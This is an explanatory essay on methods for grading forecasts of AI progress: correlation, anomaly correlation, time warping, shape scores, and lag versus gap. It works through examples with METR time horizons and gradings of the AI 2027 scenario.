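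A forecast can correlate highly with the outcome even when the two curves have different shapes. Suppose a forecast of runaway progress has each period bringing twice as many doublings as the one before, for cumulative totals of 0, 1, 3, 7 and 15. It ends at 32,768 hours, nearly four years of continuous work, while the actual figure is 16 hours. Its skill against "no change" is −3.6, but its correlation with the outcome is 0.93, just below D's 0.95.

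Correlation can't settle some of the most important disagreements in AI forecasting. Over two years, METR's doubling time since 2019 (196 days) gives 3.7 doublings and the one since 2024 (89 days) gives 8.2, so the predicted horizons end up about 22-fold apart. But both forecasts are straight lines on a logarithmic scale, so their correlations with the outcome on that scale will be identical whatever happens.

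A long trend also inflates the skill score if the reference is the observed mean. A forecast that is one doubling too low throughout, like B, has a skill of 0.5 over five dates. If the same growth continues to an eleventh date and the forecast is still one doubling too low, its skill is 0.9. The forecast's errors are the same size, but the mean fits the series worse as it climbs. The observed mean is a suitable reference for quantities that fluctuate around a stable level, but for growth it is better used only in the algebra.

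### Subtract a reference first

Weather forecasters have a similar problem with the seasons. Anyone can predict that July will be warmer than January, and over a whole year this alone produces a high correlation between predicted and observed temperatures. This is why they use the anomaly correlation, which subtracts the long-term average first. An anomaly is a value minus the reference value for its date, written c, and the anomaly correlation coefficient is

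AC = Σ(f − c)(o − c) / √[Σ(f − c)² × Σ(o − c)²].

This version is uncentred. The centred version also subtracts the average anomaly from each row before multiplying, as Pearson's formula subtracts f̄ and ō. Both are in common use, so a published figure should be labelled as centred or uncentred.

Subtracting "no change" from a growth curve removes the same number from every date, so the centred version is still the ordinary correlation. The reference has to include the growth that anybody would have expected. Suppose the horizon had been growing by 0.75 doublings per period before the example begins, so the trend forecast is 0, 0.75, 1.5, 2.25 and 3. Progress was then somewhat faster than the trend, with anomalies of 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1.

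| Forecast | Ordinary correlation | Centred anomaly correlation | Uncentred anomaly correlation | Skill against the trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | −15 |
| B | 1 | 1 | −0.33 | −1.67 |
| C | 1 | −1 | −1 | −3 |
| D | 0.95 | 0.45 | 0.77 | 0.47 |

The subtraction lowers forecast C's score from 1 to −1, since its author expected progress to slow down relative to the trend, but progress sped up. This improves on ordinary correlation because shared growth no longer raises the score.

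Forecast A still gets full marks in both versions. It correctly predicted faster progress than the trend, but by the last date it was 5 doublings above the trend, while the outcome was only 1 above. Bonavita and Geer, who work on forecast verification at the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, explain this with geometry. If the anomalies at all dates are the coordinates of an arrow, the uncentred anomaly correlation is the cosine of the angle between the forecast's arrow and the outcome's. A's arrow points in the same direction as the outcome's but is five times as long, which doesn't affect the angle.

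The centred and uncentred versions score B differently. B's anomalies run from −1 to 0, while the true ones run from 0 to 1. The centred version removes this constant gap and gives B a score of 1. The uncentred version keeps the gap and gives B −0.33, because B was below the trend at nearly every date while the outcome was above it. Siegert and colleagues recommend the uncentred version to anyone who wants the score to reflect bias, but it reflects bias only in part. An error like A's, which multiplies every anomaly by the same factor, also raises the forecast's average, yet the uncentred score stays at 1.

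D still has a lower anomaly correlation than A, even though it is the only forecast here that beats the trend. Its errors are as small as before, but the departures from the trend it had to predict are also small, so errors of half a doubling distort the pattern much more. The anomaly correlation is narrower than skill because it measures only whether the forecaster knew when, and in which direction, progress would depart from the trend.

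### The case for correlation

Solar power forecasting shows a weakness of squared-error skill, which is that a forecast adjusted to minimise squared error is usually too smooth. Bonavita and Geer point out that a weather centre can lower its squared error by damping its forecasts, without predicting anything better. An AI forecaster who thinks that progress will either boom or stall can do the same by predicting something in between. Some people prefer correlation because it doesn't reward scaling a forecast down by a constant factor.

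Mayer and Yang (2024), in *Potential root mean square error skill score*, turn this into a formal proposal. They compared 32,400 sets of day-ahead forecasts for solar power, each covering a full year at 15-minute intervals and each made with a different chain of physical models. The set with the lowest squared error had a skill of 36.13%, and the set with the lowest average absolute error had 33.65%. (Their skill scores use the square root of the mean squared error.) Most of the gap came from how the forecasts were calibrated. Their proposed score replaces the forecast's error with the error it would have after a straight-line correction:

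potential skill = 1 − √[(1 − r²) / (1 − γ²)],

where γ is the correlation between each observation and the one that was known when the forecast was issued. On this score the two sets had 36.42% and 36.07%, so the underlying methods were almost equally good. Someone choosing a method to develop further would want to know that, and actual skill alone would have hidden it.

Mayer and Yang also note that heavily biased forecasts look skilful as well. The formula was designed for quantities that fluctuate, so it can fail on growth curves. On a perfectly steady trend, each value predicts the next one exactly after a linear correction, which makes γ equal to 1 and the formula divide by zero.

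People also favour correlation because it has no units, which seems to make it comparable across measures. Skill scores have no units either. And although changing minutes to hours leaves a correlation alone, changing hours to doublings does not: A's correlation is 1 in doublings and 0.97 in hours. Nor does a given correlation mean the same accuracy on different measures. If the outcome had grown by only a quarter of a doubling per period and D's errors had been the same size, its correlation would have been 0.45 instead of 0.95. A league table of correlations would favour forecasts of whatever was growing fastest. Skill also depends on how much a measure moves, but the grader has at least named the reference that produces the difference. (Correlations taken across many indicators on one date have separate problems.)

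The better argument is that a reader can often correct a forecast's level. Someone who saw after the first three dates that A was running at twice the real speed could have halved the remaining predictions and got the last two dates exactly right. B and C could also be corrected from their first three dates, because the errors in all three forecasts are perfectly regular. D is a good forecast with ordinary, irregular errors, and this kind of correction makes it worse. The straight line fitted to its first three dates is 0.125 + 0.75 × forecast, which changes the last two predictions from 2.5 and 4 to 2 and 3.1. The outcomes were 3 and 4, so the mean squared error for those dates rises from 0.13 to 0.88.

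Bonavita and Geer state that, in general, a later correction works only as well as somebody can diagnose the fault, and only if the statistics stay the same. A solar plant supplies thousands of observations a year from the same panels, but AI forecasters have a handful of dates, and both the pace of progress and the tests have changed within a few years. The corrected version of A is a new forecast, so it should get its own grade on dates after the correction, while the grade for the original has to reflect what its readers were told.

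Small samples make the correlation uncertain. Siegert and colleagues compared two versions of a model that forecast summer temperatures in central Europe over 17 years. The correlation was 0.56 for one version (95% confidence interval 0.11 to 0.82) and 0.80 for the other (0.52 to 0.92). They advise using about 40 years of past forecasts to detect such improvements. By the same method, D's correlation of 0.95 over five dates has an interval from 0.41 to nearly 1. Even that interval is too narrow, because the method assumes independent observations, and successive points on a growth curve depend on each other.

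*The coefficients of correlation and determination as measures of performance in forecast verification* (Murphy, 1995) concluded that the correlation and its square cannot by themselves support firm conclusions about forecasting performance. A grader who wants to report a correlation should put it after the skill score, the mean error and the ratio of the spreads. For forecast A, the grader would report a skill of 0 against "no change", a mean overestimate of two doublings, a spread twice the outcome's, and a correlation of 1.

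## Score likeness of shape when shape is the question

Correlation ignores a forecast's level and spread, but it still compares forecast and outcome date by date. A forecast that describes a surge correctly but places it in the wrong week can have a negative correlation with the outcome, and a larger squared error than a forecast of no surge. Shape scores avoid this by allowing for shifts in time or by comparing both curves with a few standard shapes. They work well for epidemics and storms, which rise and fall. Most AI curves only rise, and on those curves a forecast that gets the shape backwards can still receive a perfect shape score.

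### A surge in the wrong week

Suppose a forecaster predicts that weekly cases of a disease, in thousands, will be 0, 0, 3, 1 and 0, and the actual counts are 0, 4, 1, 0 and 0. The surge was only slightly larger than predicted, but it came a week earlier. Pointwise error, which compares values for the same date, penalizes this timing mistake twice, once for missing the surge in week 2 and again for predicting one in week 3, when it had mostly passed. The forecast's mean squared error is 4.2, which is worse than the 3.4 for a forecast of zero cases every week.

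Meteorologists call this the double penalty. They noticed it when they moved to weather models with finer grids, which produced more realistic maps but often scored worse. Goeber and Wilson, in *Why, when a model resolution is improved, do the forecasts often verify worse?*, explain it with a band of rain that covers one of two neighbouring areas. A forecast that puts the band in the other area has a root mean squared error of 1, while one that puts half the rain in each area has an error of 0.5. The sharp forecast beats the even one only if its band overlaps the real band by more than three quarters. *Proper Scoring Rules for Multivariate Probabilistic Forecasts based on Aggregation and Transformation* (2024) credits a 2008 paper by Ebert with identifying the effect, and *Fixing the Double Penalty in Data-Driven Weather Forecasting* (2025) cites 1995 work by Hoffman and colleagues.

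The penalty is sometimes fair. A surge predicted for week 3 didn't help a hospital that needed extra nurses in week 2. But a health ministry deciding whether to keep a reserve of nurses would have learned something useful from the late forecast and nothing from the flat one. Goeber and Wilson say that the better forecast depends on how much the customer loses from a missed event and from a false alarm.

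One way to remove the double penalty is to average the forecast and the outcome over neighbouring places or dates before comparing them. This works only for shifts smaller than the neighbourhood. *Investigating How the Fractions Skill Score and Brier Divergence Skill Score Reflect* found that two scores of this kind still favour forecasts that are too uniform, though the fractions skill score does so less in small neighbourhoods.

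### Bend time, then measure the distance

Dynamic time warping stretches and compresses time until two curves match as closely as possible, then measures the remaining distance between them. Engineers developed it to recognize spoken words, which people say at different speeds. *The Dynamic Time Warping as a Means to Assess Solar Wind* (Samara, Laperre and colleagues, 2021) sets out the procedure for forecasts of the stream of particles from the sun.

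The grader first makes a distance table, with a row for each forecast date and a column for each outcome date. Each cell contains the absolute difference between the forecast value for that row and the outcome value for that column. In the example, the cell for the third forecast value and the second outcome is |3 − 4| = 1.

A path through the table then pairs forecast dates with outcome dates. It runs from the top left corner to the bottom right, so the first dates match each other and so do the last. From each cell it may move one step right, down or diagonally down and right, so it never goes back in time or skips a date. One value may match several values in the other series.

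The cost of a path is the sum of the distances in its cells. To find the cheapest one without trying them all, the grader fills in a second table:

D(i, j) = distance(i, j) + min[D(i − 1, j − 1), D(i − 1, j), D(i, j − 1)].

Each entry is the lowest cost of reaching that cell. The cheapest path is in bold.

| Forecast | Outcome 0 | Outcome 4 | Outcome 1 | Outcome 0 | Outcome 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
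| 0 | **0** | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 0 | **0** | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 3 | 3 | **1** | 3 | 6 | 8 |
| 1 | 4 | 4 | **1** | 2 | 3 |
| 0 | 4 | 8 | 2 | **1** | **1** |

The number in the last cell is the warping distance. Here it is 1, which is the error in the height of the surge (3 instead of 4). The delay adds nothing to the distance. The forecast of zero cases has a warping distance of 5, so the ranking reverses.

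Without a limit on the bending, a surge predicted for January could match one in December. Samara and colleagues allow matches only within two days, because that was about the largest arrival error of the solar wind model they were testing. With a limit of one week, the distance in the example is still 1. With a limit of zero, it is 7, the ordinary sum of the pointwise errors. The limit sets how late a forecast can be without penalty, so the grader should fix it before seeing the outcome.

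The ends of the series need care too, because warping must match the first points of the two series to each other, and the last points to each other. Samara and colleagues compared a solar wind record with a copy of itself shifted by one day. The warping distance was zero when they filled the gaps at the ends by repeating the end values, but 5,243 when they used the real measurements from the day before. They recommend choosing a period that begins and ends when little is happening.

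A distance of 5,243 means little on its own, so they divide it by the warping distance of a flat line at the observed average, which was 253,850. The ratio is 0.02, and subtracting it from 1 gives a skill score of 0.98 with the flat line as the reference. In two of their test periods, the solar wind model beat the flat line on warping distance but lost to it on squared error, because it predicted the ups and downs but at the wrong times.

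### Put a price on the delay

Warping can also hide a useless forecast, because a late copy of the outcome has nearly the right shape. In *Dynamic Time Warping as a New Evaluation for Dst Forecast*, Laperre, Amaya and Lapenta (2020) trained a neural network to predict disturbances in the Earth's magnetic field up to six hours ahead. Its correlation and squared error were about as good as those in recent publications, but a plot showed that it behaved much like persistence, which repeats the latest measurement. The warping path with the smallest total distance shows this lag, and the researchers based a new measure on that path.

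The temporal distortion index measures how far the path strays from the table's diagonal, which it follows when every date matches itself. The index is the area between the path and the diagonal, divided by the whole area on one side of the diagonal. It is 0 when no bending was needed and 1 at the maximum. In the example, the area between the path and the diagonal is 3.5 and the whole area on one side is 8, so the index is 0.44. Frías-Paredes and colleagues introduced the index in 2016, according to *Benchmarking of Deep Learning Irradiance Forecasting Models from Sky Images* (2021), which discusses it as a measure for solar forecasts.

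Le Guen and Thome (2021), in *Deep Time Series Forecasting with Shape and Temporal Criteria*, combine the two measures into a loss, the quantity that a neural network learns to minimize:

loss = α × warping distance + (1 − α) × temporal distortion.

The distortion term adds up (i − j)² along the path, so a match two dates apart adds four times as much to the penalty as a match one date apart. A different weighting can penalize late forecasts more than early ones. A smooth approximation replaces the minimum in the warping formula, because training requires a loss that changes smoothly with the predictions.

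They wanted to replace squared error in training because it makes forecasts too smooth. In their main comparison, they trained two types of network on three datasets (artificial step changes, electrocardiograms and road traffic), using squared error, warping alone or the combined loss. In all six experiments, the combined loss gave a smaller warping distance and less temporal distortion than squared error. The difference was statistically significant in five experiments for warping distance and in three for temporal distortion. Networks trained on warping alone also produced sharp curves, but often placed the changes at the wrong time.

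For the recurrent network on electrocardiograms, training on the combined loss instead of squared error cut warping distance by about 10% and temporal distortion by about 20%, but raised squared error by 43%. In three of the six experiments, the two losses did equally well on squared error.

Le Guen and Thome needed a single number for training, but a grader can report shape error and timing distortion separately. Combining them requires a weight, which sets how many units of error a delay counts as. Low distortion alone doesn't show that a forecast is good, because the alignment path can follow the diagonal exactly while the forecast values are far from the outcomes. When Le Guen and Thome moved nearly all the weight to timing, both the shape error and the squared error rose sharply.

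### Compare both curves with named shapes

An epidemic forecaster may only want to say that a surge is coming or that cases are about to peak. Srivastava, Singh and Lee (2022) built a score for such forecasts in *Shape-based Evaluation of Epidemic Forecasts*. They chose six shapes, which they call shapelets, for a four-week forecast: a surge (1, 2, 4, 8), a steady increase (1, 2, 3, 4), a rise that slows as it nears its peak (−1, −0.5, −0.25, −0.125), a steady decrease, an accelerating fall after the peak, and a flat line.

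Putting each forecast into one category would treat a surge mistaken for a steady increase as severely as one mistaken for a decrease. They instead measure how much a curve resembles every shape. For the five sloping shapes, the resemblance is

(1 − φ) × correlation with the shape,

where φ is the curve's flatness, 1 for no change at all and close to 0 for a steep curve. Without this separate treatment of flatness, even a tiny rise could count as a perfect steady increase. The resemblance to the flat shape is 2φ − 1. Each curve then has six numbers, and the score is the cosine of the angle between the forecast's six and the outcome's six. It runs from −1 to 1.

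Srivastava and colleagues applied the score to weekly forecasts of COVID-19 cases and deaths in US states, which many research groups had submitted to a shared hub. They compared two ways of combining the groups' forecasts. The hub's method averages the predicted numbers, and a new method averages the six resemblances. For cases, the new method scored 0.57 and the hub's scored 0.40. When the trend was changing, the new method scored 0.42 for cases and 0.77 for deaths, while the hub's scored −0.03 and 0.55.

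The researchers suggest that individual models often predicted the turn, but averaging their numbers erased it. That is plausible, since a few early surges and a few late ones average to a gentle hump. But the new method averages the same six numbers that the score compares, which gives it an advantage on that score. The study also leaves out the probability ranges the groups submitted.

### Curves that only rise

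Warping has very little to match in a rising curve. Suppose a time horizon is 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 4 and 4 doublings above its starting value on seven successive dates, and the forecast was 0, 0, 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4. The outcome climbs and then levels off, while the forecast stays level and then climbs. By the last date, progress has stalled in the outcome but not in the forecast.

The mean squared error is 2, but the warping distance is zero. Warping matches the forecast's three zeros to the outcome's first value, its 1, 2 and 3 to their counterparts, and its final 4 to the outcome's last three values. The distance is zero whenever two rising curves pass through the same values in the same order, however long each stays at them. Limiting the warping to two periods leaves the distance at zero, and limiting it to one period raises the distance to 4. The temporal distortion index is 0.56, so a grader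 who reports it will at least notice a problem.

Shapelets have a similar weakness, because any two rising shapes correlate strongly. The surge and the slowing rise bend in opposite directions, but their correlation is 0.84. Their full score is even higher, because both also resemble the steady increase and differ from the flat line and the two falling shapes. A forecast of runaway growth scores 0.99 against an outcome that is levelling off, if both are steep enough for flatness to be negligible.

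### Questions that are about shape

In *Temporal Predictive Multiplicity*, Albini, Mishra and colleagues (2026) compared 19 neural network designs on 11 datasets and found that models with nearly the same error often predicted very different paths, including changes in opposite directions. They point out that no single distance captures size, direction, shape and timing without mixing them up. For AI progress, three questions are mainly about shape, and each needs its own measure.

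| Question | What to compare | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Will progress level off? | Growth over the last few periods | Error in doublings |
| Will it speed up or slow down? | Growth in the second half minus growth in the first half | Skill against steady growth |
| Will it come in steps? | Growth in each period | Warping distance with a fixed limit, plus temporal distortion |

For the curves above, the outcome grew by 0 doublings over the last two periods and the forecast grew by 2, so the forecast was clearly wrong about levelling off. The second measure, the bend, is 1 − 3 = −2 for the outcome and 3 − 1 = +2 for the forecast. The forecast is off by 4, while steady growth, with a bend of 0, is off by 2. The forecast's skill is therefore 1 − 4/2 = −1, although it got a perfect score under warping.

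A correctly predicted downward bend doesn't settle the dispute between sigmoid and exponential forecasts, because growth that merely slows bends downwards too.

When progress comes in jumps, the double penalty returns and warping is useful again. Suppose growth is 0, 3, 0, 0, 3 and 0 doublings over six periods. One forecaster predicts both jumps one period late, and another predicts steady growth of one doubling per period. The steady forecast has the lower mean squared error, 2 against 6. But its warping distance is 8, against 3 for the late jumps, so warping correctly ranks the forecaster who expected jumps higher. The late forecast's distance of 3 comes entirely from the end of the series, where its second jump has to be matched with a period of no growth. Adding a period of no growth to the end of both series would remove it.

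### How many observations a shape needs

Two dates can show only whether a curve rose or fell. Three can show a bend, and four can show a bend that reverses. More generally, Srivastava and colleagues show algebraically that w dates allow only w − 1 independent shapes when you ignore the curve's level. These minimums assume perfect measurements.

With measurement error, the number depends on how large a bend the grader wants to detect. Suppose n models come out at even intervals, each with an independent error whose standard deviation is σ doublings. If the grader fits a parabola to the logarithms, the standard error of the bend is

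σ × (n − 1)²/2 × √[180 / (n(n² − 1)(n² − 4))].

Suppose σ is half a doubling. One forecaster expects three doublings in each of two years, which is a bend of zero. Another expects four in the first year and two in the second, a bend of −2. For an 80% chance of telling that bend from zero at the usual 5% significance level, the bend has to be about 2.8 times its standard error. This requires 18 models, six more than METR's first trend had. If the second forecaster instead expects 3.5 doublings and then 2.5, a bend of −1, the test requires 85 models.

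To detect a bend, observing for longer helps more than measuring extra models. If growth slows at a constant rate, the bend is four times as large over two years as over one. Related models share errors, so the amount of data needed is higher than the formula gives.

Steps are harder to see, because a single point on a plateau fits a smooth climb just as well. The grader needs at least two observations on each plateau, and more if the error is large compared with the jump. If a benchmark gets one new result per quarter, nobody can check a forecast that its scores will jump every three months.

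## Separate errors of timing from errors of size

*AI 2027* predicted that the leading AI company would be worth $500 billion in June 2025. OpenAI was worth $300 billion when the scenario came out that April and reached $500 billion in October. A grader can say that the June prediction was $200 billion too high, that it was four months too early, or that the predicted growth was about twice as fast as the real growth. All three are correct, but each implies something different about the rest of the scenario, so the grader has to work out which will still hold at later dates.

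### Three ways to measure one miss

The gap is the difference between forecast and outcome on a fixed date t:

gap = f(t) − o(t).

For a quantity that grows exponentially, the grader should calculate it in doublings. The lag is the difference between two dates, the one on which the outcome first reaches a fixed value v and the one on which the forecast does:

lag = T_o(v) − T_f(v).

A positive lag means that reality came later than the forecast. The pace multiplier compares the same two dates as durations, counted from the forecast's starting date t₀:

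pace multiplier = (T_f(v) − t₀) / (T_o(v) − t₀).

If a forecaster predicts that something will take six months and it takes twelve, the lag is six months and the multiplier is 0.5, which means progress was half as fast as predicted.

A grader can calculate the gap as soon as the forecast date arrives, but can't calculate the lag or the multiplier until the outcome reaches the predicted value. *AI 2027* predicted a score of 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025. A co-author later said this meant the end of August, five months after publication. At the end of December, nine months after publication, the best score was still only 81%. The grader could then conclude only that the multiplier for the 85% prediction was below 5/9, or 0.56.

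Alternatively, the grader can find when the forecast predicted the score that was actually reached. On a straight line from 72% in early April to 85% at the end of August, the forecast reaches 81%, the actual score at the end of the year, after about three and a half months. Nine months had passed by then, so the multiplier was roughly 3.5/9, or about 0.4. The same calculation for the end of August, when the best score was 74.5%, gives 0.19. Both figures depend on the straight line, which is the grader's guess about what the forecaster expected between the two dates.

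### On an exponential, late and low are the same

Suppose a quantity starts at o₀ and doubles every d months, and a forecaster predicts each value L months after it really arrives. The outcome and the forecast are

o(t) = o₀ × 2^(t/d)

f(t) = o(t − L) = o₀ × 2^((t − L)/d) = o(t) / 2^(L/d).

The delay L appears only in the factor 2^(L/d), which is the same at every date. A forecast that is L months late is therefore the same curve as one that is too low by that factor throughout. With a doubling time of four months, a forecast that is eight months late is too low by a factor of four. The forecaster may have underestimated today's systems or expected progress to start later, but you can't tell which from the two curves.

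The time lag that a gap in size represents depends on the doubling time. A fourfold gap equals a lag of about six months at METR's doubling time since 2024 (89 days) and 13 months at its doubling time since 2019 (196 days). A grader who converts a gap into a lag should therefore say which doubling time they used.

A bend in the curve can distinguish an error of timing from an error of size. In the next example, the outcome doubles twice per period until date 2 and once per period afterwards. One forecast predicts the same curve one period late, and the other predicts it two doublings too low.

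| Date | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | 0 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
| One period late | −2 | 0 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| Two doublings too low | −2 | 0 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |

The forecasts are identical up to date 2. After that, the late forecast stays one period late, while its gap shrinks from two doublings to one. The low forecast stays two doublings low, but its delay grows from one period to two. The measurement that stays the same across the bend describes the error better.

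A ceiling also lets you separate the two kinds of error. In the earlier hospital example, the share using the new system levelled off at 40% instead of 80%. The share reached 30% late but never reached 60%, so the error at 60% can't be described as a lag. Dated events can help too. If a forecaster expects time horizons to jump when a certain data centre opens in March, and the jump comes in June, the forecast was three months early, whatever the horizon was before the jump.

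If a trajectory has no bend, ceiling or dated event, the grader should report the error as either timing or size, give its conversion to the other, and count it only once. Dynamic time warping doesn't help here, because on a straight line it treats nearly the whole error as timing.

### A constant lag makes the multiplier drift

A grader can easily mistake a lag for a difference in pace, as with two of the earlier forecasts. The outcome doubled once per period. Forecast B had every value one period late, and forecast C grew at half the real pace. The table continues both forecasts past their original end.

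| Doublings reached | Date in reality | Date in B | Multiplier for B | Date in C | Multiplier for C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 3 | 1.5 | 4 | 2 |
| 3 | 3 | 4 | 1.33 | 6 | 2 |
| 4 | 4 | 5 | 1.25 | 8 | 2 |

After one doubling, progress appears to be twice as fast as either forecast predicted. Halving B's remaining times would then move its forecast for the fourth doubling from 5 to 2.5. That doubling came at 4, so the correction would have increased B's error from 1 period to 1.5. The same correction would have made C exactly right.

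The definitions above give

pace multiplier = 1 − lag / (time elapsed since the start).

A constant lag becomes a smaller share of the elapsed time, so the multiplier moves towards 1 even though nothing has sped up or slowed down. With a constant multiplier, the lag grows in proportion to the elapsed time. A grader needs at least two levels of the same measure to tell these cases apart.

Measurement errors also affect early multipliers more than later ones. If the doubling time is four months, an error of half a doubling in a measured time horizon shifts the lag by two months. That changes the multiplier by 0.22 nine months after the start, but by only 0.06 after three years.

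### The first grading of *AI 2027*

AI Futures Project published its first grading in February 2026, counting only results up to the end of 2025. It assigned each quantitative prediction a multiplier, grouped the predictions into categories and averaged across the categories. The results ranged from 58% to 66%, which the group summarized as roughly 65% of the scenario's pace.

Averaging the individual predictions gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. The group preferred the lower figures because 7 of the 15 predictions concern compute, which it considers less central than what AI systems can do with it. Compute growth was mostly on pace, although the group was very unsure about the size of the largest training run. If the seven compute multipliers averaged 1, the other eight would have averaged 0.53. Giving compute less weight makes sense for readers who want to know how fast capabilities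 are advancing. But the group gave this reason in the same post as the results, so readers should look at both sets of figures.

The post links to a spreadsheet with the individual calculations. Eli Lifland, one of the scenario's authors, later discussed some of the figures in the comments on a critical article on the blog Second Thoughts.

| Prediction | Pace multiplier |
|---|---|
| Revenue of the leading company | about 1.16 |
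| 80% time horizon, corrected curve | 1.04 |
| 80% time horizon, curve first published | 0.66 |
| Valuation of the leading company | 0.44 |
| Speedup of AI research by AI | 0.17 |

The revenue figure follows from Lifland's explanation that revenue and valuation together averaged 80%. OpenAI's annualized revenue had reached about $20 billion, compared with the predicted $18 billion.

The valuation case shows how such a multiplier arises. Early April to the end of June is three months, and early April to the start of October is six, which gives 0.5. Counting to the middle of June and the middle of October instead gives 2.5/6.5, or 0.38. The group's 0.44 lies between the two. When the dates are this close to the start, moving either one by a few weeks changes the multiplier a lot.

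Official valuations of private companies also move in steps, because they change only when investors buy shares. If OpenAI's valuation was still $500 billion at the end of December, the multiplier on that day was 3/9, or 0.33, and it would have jumped at the next deal. A few months after the grading, Lifland thought valuations were about on trend for the scenario's $1 trillion in April 2026. A reader disagreed, citing an estimate of $852 billion for OpenAI, but Lifland trusted prices from private markets more.

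For time horizon, the answer depends on which forecast the grader uses. The graph that AI Futures Project first published with the scenario contained an error, and measured progress was 0.66 times as fast as that curve. It was 1.04 times as fast as a central curve from the same model without the error. Both curves are meant to match the speed of *AI 2027*, in which AI becomes a superhuman coder in March 2027. Rescaling that date gives early 2028 using the 0.66 multiplier and early 2027 using 1.04. The published curve is the right one for grading what readers were told, and the corrected curve is the right one for grading the model.

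### When the starting value changes

The Second Thoughts article argued that the 65% mostly reflected things like benchmark scores and data centre construction, which are weak evidence of what AI can do in the real world. In the article's view, the most important part of the forecast was how much AI speeds up AI research, and that stood at only 17%.

Kokotajlo and Lifland replied that the 17% was low mainly because they had revised the starting value. After the scenario came out, METR published a trial in which software developers took longer on their tasks when they could use AI tools. Kokotajlo and Lifland lowered their estimate of the speedup in early 2025, and their new estimate for the end of that year was about what they had originally assumed for the beginning. Kokotajlo said the slope was similar to what they had expected, but the whole line had shifted down.

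Suppose, for example, that a scenario has AI speeding up research by 20% at the start and by 32% a year later, but revised estimates put the true figures at 10% and 22%. Measured from the scenario's starting value, the speedup has grown by 2 of the predicted 12 points, for a multiplier of 0.17. Measured from the revised starting value, it has grown by all 12, for a multiplier of 1. Reporting that the scenario was ten points too high on both dates would be clearer than giving either multiplier. If the predicted and actual speedups each grow by another 12 points the next year, the first multiplier rises to 14/24, or 0.58, even though neither is growing any faster.

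Lifland's reply described the pace as "17% slower" than predicted. That would be a multiplier of 0.83, which doesn't fit his explanation of why the number is so low, so 0.17 is the more likely reading. The blog's author added corrections to his article. His broader objection still has some merit, because the speedup is an educated guess, as Lifland acknowledged, and much of the scenario depends on it. Kokotajlo answered that revenue, which is closely tied to real-world capability, had risen above the scenario's prediction since the grading.

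### The second grading

In August 2026, AI Futures Project raised its estimate to roughly 70 to 90%, depending on which measures it included and how it averaged them. Since its previous estimate, the group had removed the benchmark predictions for mid-2025 and the compute predictions for late 2025. It also left out the computing budget of the leading Chinese company because it had too little data, and split the research speedup into separate estimates for publicly available AI systems and systems that companies use internally.

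Dropping SWE-bench, where progress was far behind the scenario, raises the average, while dropping compute predictions that were mostly on pace may lower it. Dropping expired predictions makes sense for measuring the current pace, but a grade for the whole forecast should include them. Since the group didn't publish a score for the same set of predictions on both dates, nobody can tell how much of the rise from 65% came from faster progress.

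A constant lag could also explain the rise. A multiplier of 0.65 at the end of 2025, nine months after the start, means reality was just over three months behind the forecast. The same lag in August 2026, 16 months after the start, would give a multiplier of 0.80, in the middle of the new range.

The group's biggest error in the second grading was about public attention to AI, which hadn't risen in the survey chosen to measure it. The group thought AI had become much more prominent and wondered whether another measure would have been better. Public attention is a fair thing to grade in a scenario about society, but it is a poor measure of the speed of technical progress, so it doesn't belong in a multiplier used to predict when AI can automate coding.

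### Claims that the authors judged themselves

AI Futures Project also reviewed the scenario's prose and judged most of it to be on pace in 2025. It counted some misses, such as how far the leading company is ahead of its rivals, which the scenario puts at three to nine months and the group estimated at zero to two. It noted that one passage, about how companies train models to follow a written specification, was already true when the scenario was published, so a forecast of "no change" would have been right too.

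Other verdicts are harder to accept. AI Futures Project considered bioweapon capabilities on track because OpenAI and Anthropic had moved their models to higher risk levels. A reader objected in the comments that both companies had described these steps as precautions, and that the underlying studies mostly tested how much the models helped novices. Another reader asked why the group counted predictions about Agent-1, a fictional AI system, as mostly correct when no real system had the time horizon that Agent-1 seemed to have in the scenario's graph.

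The August update called the section on early 2026, about the automation of coding, "very on-point". It counted the next section as more of a miss, because China had apparently not merged its AI projects or made acquiring compute a national priority. Both judgments may well be right, but the people who made them also wrote the scenario. To avoid this problem, a grader can give outsiders the text and the evidence and ask for their verdicts before showing them the authors' own.

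### What outside graders found

*Agents lag behind AI 2027′s schedule* (2025) checked the scenario's two benchmark predictions for mid-2025 in July 2025, three and a half months after the scenario was published. The best score on OSWorld, a test of basic computer tasks, was 45% instead of the predicted 65%, and the best score on SWE-bench Verified was 75% instead of 85%. The article doubled the length of the whole timeline, based on a guess that these milestones would take six months rather than three. This moved self-improving AI from mid-2027 to 2029.

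A co-author replied that "mid 2025" meant the end of August, though he agreed that the results pointed to slightly longer timelines. His definition makes the forecast period five months instead of three. If the milestones took six months, the multiplier would be 0.83 rather than 0.5, and self-improving AI would arrive in late 2027.

*Checking in on AI-2027* (2025), written that October, was more favourable. It concluded that the scenario's predictions for August had essentially come true in September, about a month late. Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model, had scored 62% on OSWorld-Verified and 82% on SWE-bench Verified at the end of September. A few days later, another system reached 70% on OSWorld-Verified.

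The OSWorld result supports the verdict if the grader accepts the newer version of the test. That version fixed faults in the original, but it raised one older model's score from 28% to 36% and lowered another's from 38% to 31%. The SWE-bench result doesn't support the verdict, because 82% is still short of 85%. Until a model reaches 85%, the grader can only put a lower limit on the lag. The 82% came from letting the model make many attempts in parallel and choosing among them. AI Futures Project's figure of 74.5% for the summer excludes results obtained this way.

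Readers of the same data variously concluded that progress was 20 to 25%, 33% or over 60% slower than predicted. One of them compared a real gain of two points a month with a predicted gain of three and called it 33% slower, which is a multiplier of 0.67 on the predicted pace. The original grader used "33% slower" to mean that everything would take a third longer, which is a multiplier of 0.75. For an event predicted to happen 21 months after publication, the first meaning gives about 32 months and the second gives 28. Stating the pace as a multiplier avoids this ambiguity.

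By April 2026, the independent *ai 2027 tracker one year of predictions vs reality* (2026) had sorted 53 predictions by status: 14 confirmed, 3 ahead, 10 on track, 4 behind, 13 emerging and 9 not yet testable. The first three groups make up 51% of all the predictions, but 87% if the emerging and not yet testable ones are excluded. The tracker's maintainer wrote that most capability predictions were running late, yet only four predictions are marked "behind", so some late predictions must be in the other groups.

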